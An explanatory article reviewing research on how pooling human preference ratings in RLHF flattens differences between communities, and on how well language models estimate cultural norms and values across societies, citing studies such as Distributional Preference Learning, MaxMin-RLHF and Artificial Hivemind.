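Suppose 60 percent of the raters come from a community that prefers "decide for yourself" nine times in ten, and the other 40 percent come from one that prefers it two times in ten. If nobody records which community each rater comes from, the data show only that "decide for yourself" wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 percent of the comparisons.

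| Ratings used | "Decide for yourself" wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger community only | 90% | 2.2 |
| Smaller community only | 20% | −1.4 |
| Both, pooled | 62% | 0.49 |

The pooled gap describes neither community. The developer would get the same gap and the same reward if everyone everywhere mildly preferred "decide for yourself" and chose it 62 percent of the time, even though that situation calls for a different chatbot.

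Training a model to maximise the pooled reward makes things worse, because the model then always gives the answer with the higher score, however small the gap. As a result, four in five people in the smaller community get the answer they don't want. Across both communities, 62 percent of people get the answer they would choose, compared with 86 percent if the chatbot gave each community its favourite answer.

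In practice, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which softens the effect. The best the model can then do is

odds of an answer after tuning = odds before tuning × e^(gap / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model began by giving the two answers equally often, a β of 1 would lead it to say "decide for yourself" 62 percent of the time. With a β of 0.1, it would do so 99 percent of the time. Neither setting lets the model treat the two communities differently.

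*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper that also uses a 60/40 split, points out that the losses add up. Someone may be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once. If each of these independently split people 60 to 40, a model that followed the majority on all three would fully suit only about 22 percent of its users.

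### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a general account of what pooling does. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's ratings but isn't given to the reward model as input. Examples include the rater's community, a passing mood, and instructions that told some raters to reward helpfulness and others to reward caution.

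Their main example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Their ratings teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps them slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money. Suppose that 80 percent of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 20 points. Mentioning it gains the average user 3.2 points, yet four out of five users prefer an answer that leaves it out.

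The chatbot makes this mistake because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the rewards learned by the Bradley–Terry method instead rank the answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers.

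The Borda count favours the majority's choice when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the chatbot can also say "ask an elder". Of 100 raters, 60 rank "decide for yourself" first, "ask your family" second and "ask an elder" third. The other 40 rank "ask your family" first, "ask an elder" second and "decide for yourself" third.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
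|---|---|---|
| Decide for yourself | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Ask your family | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Ask an elder | 40% and 0% | 20% |

"Ask your family" now gets the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer "decide for yourself" to it. So a pooled reward can also go against what the majority prefers, depending on which answers the developer included.

Raters can manipulate pooled ratings by misreporting their preferences, just as voters can manipulate a Borda count. If the 60 falsely claimed to prefer "ask an elder" to "ask your family", the average for "ask your family" would fall to 40 percent and "decide for yourself" would win. A community that understood the system could gain influence over everyone's chatbot this way.

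### What the remedies cost

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a range of possible rewards for each answer. In one version, the reward model estimates an average and a spread, and a wide spread is a sign to the developer that something hidden is dividing the raters. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, without labelling the two kinds of rating for the model. The text of the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in estimated rewards when the model learned from the helpfulness ratings alone, but only 53 percent when it learned from both kinds together, which showed that the method had detected the conflict.

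Developers can use the spread to make a model cautious, by marking down answers whose rewards vary a lot. In tests of another version of the method, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot, this cut how often the reward model preferred a harmful answer from 32 to 13 percent. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data did so 25 percent of the time. The cautious model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at judging helpfulness, at 66 percent against 68.

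Caution makes sense when people disagree about danger. It is less useful for the job offer, because both answers divide people, and a cautious chatbot might give a bland answer that neither community wants. The method also doesn't identify who disagrees with whom, so the chatbot can't use it to choose an answer for a particular user.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose protecting the group that a model serves worst. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common form of preference tuning.) They prove that a single reward cannot fully match a distinctive group's true reward, and that the minimum error grows as the group's preferences become more unusual and its share of the ratings shrinks. In one test, most simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The model tuned on the pooled ratings wrote very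 positive text and ignored length.

Their method has two stages. An algorithm alternates between guessing which group the ratings came from and fitting a reward function to each group, so nobody has to label the raters in advance. Training then looks for the model that gives the worst-off group the highest reward it can:

best model = the one that maximises the lowest group reward

In the job offer example, doing the best for the worst-off community means serving people less well overall. Suppose the chatbot can't tell which community a user belongs to, and the developer measures how well it serves each community by how often people get the answer they would choose. The worst-off community then does best if the chatbot gives each answer half the time. People in the smaller community get the answer they would choose 50 percent of the time instead of 20, but the rate for the larger community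 falls from 90 percent to 50, and the overall rate falls from 62 percent to 50. Putting the worst-off group first also gives a tiny group with extreme views as much protection as a large group. And because a set of comparisons shows only the differences between rewards within one group, developers have to decide how to compare rewards across groups.

A developer who knows which community a user belongs to can avoid the compromise by conditioning the reward on the group, so that the same answer gets a different score for each community. This recovers the separate gaps of 2.2 and −1.4, but it requires labels, enough raters from each group, and a way to identify each user's community.

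*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tried this for seven countries, using ratings from PRISM, the dataset that links each rating to its rater. The researchers started with a small general reward model and tuned a copy for each country. The general model was right 58.6 percent of the time about which of two answers a country's raters preferred. Tuning on all of the country's ratings raised this to 62.1 percent, and the researchers' best method reached 63.4 percent.

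Results varied widely between countries, which the averages don't show. For Mexico, ordinary tuning raised accuracy from 52 to 61 percent, while for South Africa it lowered it from 64 to 62. The tuned models also remained close to the general one. On the choices where a country's raters had disagreed with the general model, ordinary tuning produced the raters' answer only 27 percent of the time, and the best method 29 percent. Oh and colleagues don't aim to maximise this figure, since they think some of the disagreements are errors or reflect skewed views. Even so, a community that wanted its own model would have got one that differed from its raters on most of these choices.

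### When every answer on offer is much the same

Recording each rater's community doesn't help if raters are choosing between answers that express the same values. If both replies to the job question are versions of "decide for yourself", raters who would rather hear "ask your family" can't show that preference. Bhatia and colleagues found this problem in a standard preference dataset.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the Community Alignment dataset, measured how common it is. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, the researchers had prepared three replies along one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel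 map, one at each end and a balanced one between them. The fourth was a general model's default reply.

In all five countries, people's choices spread across the whole map. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model judge the values in their replies. In English, nearly everything the models wrote fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41 percent of people had preferences within the range the models covered. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

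The comparison is a little unfair to the models. People chose from options that the researchers had designed to be varied, whereas each model wrote a reply for a user it knew nothing about. Even a sensible default would vary less than the preferences of 15,000 people. But the models' replies weren't near the middle, where most people's preferences were and where a sensible default would presumably be.

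The sameness carries over into the next round of training. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional reply. They then tried to tune two models towards each end of the two axes, using four methods that ranged from putting examples in the prompt to reinforcement learning. They used a language model in place of the raters. Models tuned on ordinary replies barely differed from the originals, even when the replies came from 21 different models.

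The researchers remedied this with a simple prompt that asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent, and retrained models now beat the original in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The models evidently could express the other values but didn't unless asked. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

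### How alike the models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models mostly give similar answers. If so, people can't get much variety by switching models. The researchers studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, using 100 requests with no single right answer, and sampled 50 replies per request from each model. To compare two replies, they converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated a similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

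For 79 percent of requests, the average similarity between replies from the same model was above 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of replies. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well for replies on which people disagreed, which is where a developer most needs to know what different people want.

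How high a similarity score of 0.8 is depends on what it is compared with. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that the original comparison overstated how similar the models' replies were. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those for replies to unrelated requests, which come to about 0.11. But two replies to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs with different ideas, the typical score was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61 percent of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8 under settings meant to increase variety, so the effect is real but much smaller than it first appeared.

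They also tested the best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time nearly always produced a river or a weaver. Of 750 replies from 15 newer models, 81 percent used a river and only 14 percent a weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. Time is a topic that draws unusually uniform answers, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity, so we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's without collecting human answers too.

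Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supplied human answers in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They compared 23 open models with volunteers who had answered the same 390 prompts in 13 languages:

| Answers from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every one of the 13 languages except Basque. The result for a single model held in all 13, and also when the researchers just counted shared strings of letters. There were only about three human answers per prompt. The models' answers were also four times as long as the human ones, but cutting all answers to the same maximum length barely changed the single-model result. The gap between models and people tended to be wider in languages that a model handled well. Davey and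 colleagues take this as a sign that models lose variety as they become more competent. If so, better language skills alone won't restore it.

None of this shows that pooled ratings cause the sameness. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that when models continued Reddit conversations, those that had only been pretrained wrote more varied text than versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions, in every pair tested. Pretraining pools text from millions of people, so pooling by itself doesn't seem to remove the variety. More of the loss comes later, when developers teach the model what a good answer looks like, though they do this with example answers as well as ratings.

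Similar metaphors and mottos also don't show that models give similar moral advice. Two models could often use the same image but give different advice about family duty. Mihalcea and colleagues worry about a broader loss. They argue that humans owe their success to learning from one another across generations and cultures, and that a few very large models could act like a single mind and erase whole bodies of cultural knowledge. The similarity measurements make this loss easier to imagine, but they don't track how people's knowledge changes over time.

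### Noise and small samples

The best defence of pooling is that it cancels out mistakes. Raters get tired, misread answers and change their minds, and a reward fitted to a handful of them will reflect these accidents as though they were values. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank answers correctly by their average benefit if the hidden context works like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. A disagreement between communities isn't noise of this kind, because it consistently raises the ratings of some answers and lowers those of others.

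Whether pooling helps therefore depends on how much the communities differ. In the job example, the pooled figure of 62 percent is 42 points above the smaller community's true figure of 20. An estimate from one randomly chosen member of that community would have a typical error of 40 points, slightly better than the pool, and with 25 raters the typical error would fall to 8 points. But if 65 percent of the larger community and 60 percent of the smaller one preferred "decide for yourself", the pooled figure would be 63 percent, 3 points too high for the smaller community. That community would need about 270 raters of its own to do as well. Partial pooling can give more weight to a community's own ratings as they accumulate.

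These figures assume that the raters are a random sample of their community. Often they are whoever was online, spoke English and wanted the work. More raters of the same kind won't correct this, and a separate model for the community would give a few unusual people a great deal of influence. Pooling reduces their influence, but it does so by adding ratings from outsiders, not from the members of the community who never took part. A study by Oh and colleagues had to leave out several countries because PRISM included too few people from them.

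When the researchers tuned each country's model only on the choices where its raters disagreed with the general model, accuracy fell to 46.9 percent, worse than chance. This may partly reflect noise, since some of those disagreements were probably mistakes. But a model trained only on disagreements may also learn to reverse the general model's judgement everywhere, including on the many questions where the country agrees with everyone else, so accuracy could have fallen even if every rating had been sincere. Their best method gives less weight to a rating the more strongly the general model disagrees with it. This protects against errors but risks discounting a community's ratings where its values are most distinctive.

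Developers can separate noise from real differences if they collect enough ratings from each person. In Community Alignment, the typical rater made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. If the people who chose "ask your family" when the question was about a job offer also tend to choose it when the question is about marriage or a loan, their choices are unlikely to be mistakes. Tired or careless raters would also disagree with the majority, but not consistently in the same direction.

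## Whether today's general models know how cultures differ

Telling a general model where someone lives helps only if the model knows how communities differ. Researchers can test this by asking models about societies whose members have already answered the same questions.

*Which Humans?*, a 2023 study by Atari and colleagues, found that GPT's own survey answers were closest to those of people in countries culturally similar to the United States. A model that answers this way by default could still describe Kenyan or Japanese norms accurately when asked.

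### Everyday norms in 90 societies

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro know how everyday norms differ between societies. They compared the models' estimates with the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies carried out in 2023 and 2024. Participants rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 ordinary behaviours, such as singing, arguing or flirting, with one of 10 situations, such as being at a party or in a restaurant.

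The researchers gave each model the name of a society and a scenario in English, and asked it to estimate the average rating people there would give. They asked about each of almost 13,500 combinations five times and averaged the answers.

The models were good at estimating which behaviours a given society finds more acceptable. Across the 150 scenarios, their estimates for a society correlated with its survey ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. But a model could probably score well on this without knowing anything about particular cultures, because most societies share judgments such as that laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral.

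To isolate what the models knew about cultural differences, Eriksson and colleagues took one scenario at a time and compared the 90 societies. They measured the size of the differences with a ratio:

compression ratio = spread of the model's estimates / spread of the survey averages

Spread here means the standard deviation across societies. A ratio of 1 means that the model's differences are the right size, and a ratio below 1 is compression, which means that the model makes societies look more alike than they are. They then used a correlation to check whether the model had put the stricter and the more permissive societies in the right places. These invented ratings show why both measures are necessary:

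| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| One model | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Another model | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The model in the second row ranks the societies correctly but underestimates how much they differ. The model in the third row gets the size of the differences right but rates the strictest society as the most permissive.

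The four real models had both problems:

| Model | Spread compared with the survey | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 gave every society the same rating. Each model had a correlation below 0.30 in about half to two thirds of the scenarios.

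Chance explains only a little of this. The typical survey average came from 54 people, and small samples make societies look more different than they are. Correcting for that raised the models' spread to between 47 and 54 percent of the survey's. Correcting the correlations for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised them to between 0.26 and 0.40. A general tendency to avoid extreme ratings doesn't explain the models' smaller spread either, because within a society their ratings varied more from scenario to scenario than people's did.

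A developer couldn't fix the compression by doubling every difference that a model reports. A forecaster who knows little about which societies are strict does best by keeping its estimates close together. To make the squared errors as small as possible, its estimates should have this spread:

best spread = correlation with the truth × true spread

With a correlation of 0.27, the best spread for a model's estimates is 27 percent of the true spread. GPT-5's estimates already vary more than that, so stretching them would mostly magnify its mistakes. The figures are averages over 150 scenarios, and the result would differ for each, but the calculation suggests that the weak correlations are a more serious problem than the size of the differences. If a model ranked the societies correctly, a developer could correct the size of the differences with simple arithmetic.

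One weakness of the survey is that its participants were volunteers with an average age of 28, and about 70 percent were students. To check whether the models might have been describing the general population correctly, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students in 54 societies with enough student participants, then compared its estimates with the students' ratings. The correlation was 0.30, barely higher than the 0.28 it reached when the prompt just said "people". The survey also included questions about values such as belief in God, and the societies' averages on these correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with nationally representative surveys. A representative survey of everyday norms would still be a better test.

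### Better on kissing than on conversation

The models were much more accurate about cultural differences in some behaviours than in others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for bargaining, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Ranked by correlation, the behaviours came in much the same order for the other three models.

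The survey also asked people what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would object to. The more often people chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacking sense" for a behaviour, the better the models told societies apart on it. This held after the researchers accounted for how much societies differed over each scenario. They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar, so the training text contains more about them. They consider this explanation provisional because it rests on only 15 behaviours.

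If this is right, a general model would know the customs that outsiders remark on but miss many that insiders take for granted. None of the 150 scenarios involves giving money to a friend. Bargaining comes closest to the shopkeeper's concerns, and GPT-5 did poorly on it.

The models' errors were smaller for more developed countries, but most of this pattern disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues took into account how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios. They warn against concluding that the models simply know rich countries better. The models also weren't especially good at estimating what makes Western societies distinctive. When a Western society's rating differed from the world average by one point, the models' estimates moved by 0.18 to 0.29 points in the same direction, compared with 0.26 to 0.44 points for Asian societies.

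The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. A survey from 2000 to 2003 provided older ratings for 26 societies and 120 scenarios, and the researchers asked each model to estimate ratings for the present and for 20 years earlier. Three of the models got the direction of change right for 46 to 52 percent of the scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 65 percent. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56 percent. The two surveys questioned different kinds of people, so some of the measured change may not be real. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a general model will keep up with a changing community without new data.

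### The country a model assumes

When Eriksson and colleagues asked for ratings without naming a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, gave answers closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States.

But these default answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. Among the 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th, depending on the model, in how closely its actual ratings matched the default. The defaults resembled the models' own portrayal of Americans, which was partly wrong. A default that leans towards the United States therefore doesn't guarantee good advice even for Americans.

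Models show a similar default on survey questions about broader values. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) asked ten leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire on national cultures. The study covered 11 countries and their main languages. All ten models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whether their developers were American, European or Chinese.

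Naming a country often failed to shift this default. When the researchers asked in English for the perspective of an Indian person, the models' answers to 23 World Values Survey questions had a correlation of only 0.20 with Indians' answers, compared with 0.67 with Germans' answers. A user in India relying on such prompts would have got answers closer to a German's views, with some Indian adjustments.

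### What the local language adds

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also checked, for each question, whether the models' answers rose and fell between countries as people's did. These are the average correlations for three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| In English, naming the country | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| In the local language, naming the country | 0.28 | 0.38 |
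| In the local language, not naming a country | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Naming the country helped much more than using its language, and naming it in English worked better than naming it in its own language. The language changed the answers about as much as the country's name did, but those changes had little to do with how people's values differ.

Eriksson and colleagues found that using local languages helped newer models slightly. They repeated part of their test in the languages of the original questionnaires, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. Correlations across societies rose by between 0.04 and 0.12, and the models' answers differed more between societies. Better training in languages other than English might explain why the newer models gained, but one of the two studies covered values and the other covered everyday norms, which could also account for the difference in results.

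Much of the extra variation did not match the variation in the survey. With Claude Opus 4.6, the spread of the estimates doubled from 41 to 82 percent of the survey's, while the correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are an especially clear test because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two societies, in English or in Arabic. A model that seems to adapt to a culture may just be responding differently to each language.

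Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that models underestimated the differences between countries on some of the most divisive World Values Survey questions and exaggerated them on some questions where countries differ little. They measured these differences by dividing the standard deviation of each question's country averages by the mean. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the figure was 0.59 for people and at most 0.29 for the models. On abortion, it was 0.45 for people and at most 0.18 for the models. But on some qualities that adults might encourage in children, the models' answers varied about twice as much as people's. These opposite errors partly cancel out in the average across the survey's questions, which was 0.21 for people and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the models, and so seems at first to contradict the finding of compression.

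The models did best on the importance of religion, casual sex and sex before marriage. This fits the result for kissing and flirting, even though the questions, models and method were all different.

### Choosing the right answer and giving it unprompted

People usually ask an assistant what to do rather than to estimate a survey average, and a model that recognises the right answer may not give it on its own. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) compared these two abilities across 75 countries. They took 9,261 descriptions of customs from the Cultural Atlas, a reference site, and had a language model turn each into a short scenario. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom is for the host to set it aside and open it later.

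The researchers tested three open models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with 8, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Sometimes they offered two options, and sometimes they let the model write its own advice. Two other language models then judged whether the advice matched the custom. These are the percentages of answers that did:

| What the model knew | Format | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
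| No country | Two options | 70% | 78% | 76% |
| No country | Own advice | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country | Two options | 76% | 84% | 87% |
| Country | Own advice | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Country and custom | Own advice | 93% | 93% | 96% |

When told the country, the models picked the right behaviour from two options 13 to 20 percentage points more often than they recommended it when writing freely. The two-option format has an advantage, since random guessing would score 50 percent there and much less in free writing. The judges were also slightly stricter than the people who checked their work. But even if the true gap is smaller, a high score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that a model will give good advice.

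The models also showed a strong default in open-ended advice. When no country was named, their advice matched local custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. This is better evidence for cultural prompting than the everyday-norms survey provides, probably because the Cultural Atlas describes customs that people thought worth recording.

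The models' internal activations suggested the same default. Arif and colleagues measured how much the activations changed when a prompt named a country, and naming the United States changed them least in all three models. The more a country's name changed the activations, the more it improved the advice.

### Missing knowledge or poor retrieval

Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether their four models lack information about societies or have it but fail to use it. This matters to developers because a better prompt might be enough to bring out knowledge a model already has, but someone has to collect missing knowledge from the community.

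The study of 75 countries suggests that models lack some knowledge of customs and also fail to use some of what they know. When they chose the right option but gave different advice, they evidently had some knowledge that they didn't use. But even with only two options and the country named, they chose wrongly 13 to 24 percent of the time, and some of their correct choices must have been lucky guesses. Stating the custom in the prompt raised the share of good advice above 90 percent, so the models could apply the information once they had it.

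The models applied false information almost as readily. When the prompt named the country but stated the opposite of its custom, for example that Indonesian hosts open presents immediately, the share of advice that matched the real custom fell to 18 percent for Llama, 16 percent for Gemma and 43 percent for Qwen. All three did worse than when the prompt gave no information.

Arif and colleagues blocked the false statement inside each model while it was writing, to test whether the statement had erased the model's knowledge or only overridden it. In a sample of 400 scenarios, this raised the share of good advice from 18 to 58 percent for Llama and from 14 to 67 percent for Gemma. Both models were then about as accurate as if nobody had stated a custom, so the knowledge was still there.

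This is a danger for any system that tells a model about local norms. If the shopkeeper's friend claimed in the prompt that people in the shopkeeper's town always hand over a whole windfall, the model would probably base its advice on that claim, even if it had contrary information. An honest mistake would have the same effect. The tested models are small, and the largest was least affected by false statements, so leading models may be harder to mislead.

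For everyday norms, there is weak evidence that retrieval matters too. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced hidden reasoning before they answered, had higher correlations than GPT-5.4, which didn't, and Claude Opus 4.6, which ran with extended reasoning switched off. But these four models come from three companies and differ in many other ways, and even the best correlation was only 0.33.

### Advice to users in ten countries

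For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad, and put them to three leading commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other language models scored the advice in each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

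The advice did change with the country. When users wrote in English and said where they were from, the average score ranged from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany. Users in the United States who didn't name their country got advice that scored 4.23. All these averages are above the midpoint of 3, so the advice favoured individualism for every country, though only slightly for India.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models' advice was too individualist for most countries, by 0.76 points on average and by 1.85 for Nigeria. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey data implied. He takes this as a sign that the models' picture of Japan is outdated.

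These gaps are doubtful because they depend on how he converted World Values Survey answers to the same scale. On divorce, which he uses for two of the dilemmas, he gives Nigeria a score of exactly 1.00 and Japan exactly 5.00. He says that such scores mean a country's average was at the end of the survey's scale, but this would require every respondent there to have given the same extreme answer. Part of the result is also fixed in advance, because advice is scored from 1 to 5 and so can't come out as too collectivist for Nigeria or too individualist for Japan on those dilemmas. For India's attitude to married women's careers, the paper gives 2.08 in one place and 1.00 in another.

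Another weakness is that the judges' scores correlated at only 0.58 with each other. The judges were also told the user's country, so they may have scored the same advice differently for an Indian and a German. No one from any of the countries rated the answers. The audit gives some reason to think that leading models adjust their advice to the user's country while still favouring personal choice, but it can't show whether they adjust too little.

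### Which findings depend on how researchers ask

Models' survey answers can change for reasons unrelated to culture. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn review research showing that models sometimes favour the first option, and that rewording a question or adding irrelevant text can alter the answer. Larger models seem fairly consistent when researchers paraphrase a question, but less so on controversial topics. In their own tests, GPT-4 rated leisure as very important in some responses and not at all important in others, where its stated reason was that an AI doesn't need leisure. If answers are this unstable, an apparent cultural profile could result from how the questions were worded.

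The finding of compression holds up well against this objection. Random changes in a model's answers would push its estimates for different societies further apart, which would hide compression instead of creating it. A fixed habit, such as favouring certain numbers, could create it. Eriksson and colleagues tested for such a habit by asking directly how appropriate each behaviour was, and by replacing the original scale with one from 0 to 100. Across the four models and the three ways of asking, the spread of the estimates was always between 39 and 55 percent of the spread in the survey.

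The exact size of the compression is less certain. "About half" is a fair summary for English prompts, but the compression was milder in the local languages. It was also milder in the 26 societies that the older survey also covered, where the models' spread was between 53 and 68 percent of the measured spread.

Inconsistent answers are more likely to explain the weak correlations, because randomness lowers a correlation. GPT-5.4 was the least consistent of the four models when the researchers repeated a question, and correcting for noise raised its correlation from 0.24 to 0.33, which is still weak. No correlation exceeded 0.33 under any of the three ways of asking in English. Inconsistency can therefore explain some, but not most, of the models' failure to identify which societies are stricter.

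Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked each question up to 12 times with different settings, and on average 87 percent of the replies matched the most common one. This shows that the models were consistent when the wording stayed the same, but rewording the questions would be a stronger test. Their finding that a country's name works better than its language is better supported than any single correlation, because it held for both questionnaires and across the models.

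*Which Humans?* relies on an old model's answers to survey questions, the kind of evidence that wording affects most. The exact strength of the link it found (a correlation of −0.70) therefore shouldn't be given much weight today. The lean towards the United States and similar countries is better supported, since it has reappeared in ratings of everyday norms, written advice and models' internal activations.

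Developers have released newer models than the ones these studies tested. Eriksson and colleagues used some of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, to help with their code and drafts, but didn't test what they know about norms. A newer model won't necessarily know more about cultural differences. GPT-5.4, released after GPT-5, did slightly worse on both measures, although it answered without the hidden reasoning that GPT-5 used.

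## Whether models tuned to one culture do better

When a general model knows too little about a community, developers can fine-tune it on that community's survey answers or texts, add a component meant to represent culture, or build a national or regional model. Each of these takes more money and data than naming a country in a prompt, so the answers should be noticeably better.

### Tuning on survey answers

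CultureLLM (2024) was an early attempt to fine-tune language models on data about particular cultures. According to *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), such projects consistently report that tuning brings models much closer to a culture's values. But a community would want the improvement to extend to questions its members were never asked.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this with World Values Survey data from 12 countries. Each example paired a description of a real respondent with a question, and the model had to give that person's answer. The descriptions were about 60 words long and included age, country, religion, trust in other people and position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Ziaei tuned models on 15 questions and tested them on six others.

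After tuning, the best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, gave the respondent's exact answer to new questions 57.9 percent of the time, up from 49.7 percent. The gain was modest, because always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6 percent. Someone who already had the survey results could have scored 63.2 percent by giving each country's most common answer.

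The test questions weren't completely new to the model, either. Two of the six had helped determine the respondents' positions on the map, and the respondents' descriptions included those positions. All the questions also came from the same survey, so the result doesn't show that the model would give the shopkeeper better advice about her windfall.

The tuned model's answers were also much less varied than people's. This table shows how the spread of answers changed during training, as a percentage of the spread among the survey's respondents:

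| Stage of training | Exact answers | Spread in WEIRD countries | Spread in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3% | 121% | 122% |
| After tuning on example answers | 51.2% | 81% | 43% |
| After preference tuning | 49.7% | 86% | 49% |
| After tuning on the survey | 57.9% | 76% | 33% |

Most of the loss happened when the developers first tuned the model on example answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that models acquire most of their stances at this stage. Tuning the model on the survey then made its answers even less varied and widened the gap between WEIRD countries and the rest.

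The model reproduced only 11 percent of the spread in Nigerian answers. Yet it gave the exact answer for 61 percent of the Nigerian examples and 53 percent of the American ones, so a developer who checked only accuracy would think it represented Nigerians better than Americans.

Some loss of variety is reasonable, because the best guess for two people with the same description is the same even if their opinions differ. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor with only these descriptions would keep about 31 percent of the human spread on average. The model fell below this for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, which suggests that its answers didn't reflect some differences between people that their descriptions revealed.

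Making the model choose answers more randomly barely helped, because it changed only 3.7 percent of them. Ziaei also tried taking about one answer in 20 from a smaller model without the survey tuning. On the examples set aside for this test, Nigeria's spread rose from 13 to 36 percent. But the smaller model gave the exact answer only 39 percent of the time, so some of the extra variety was probably error.

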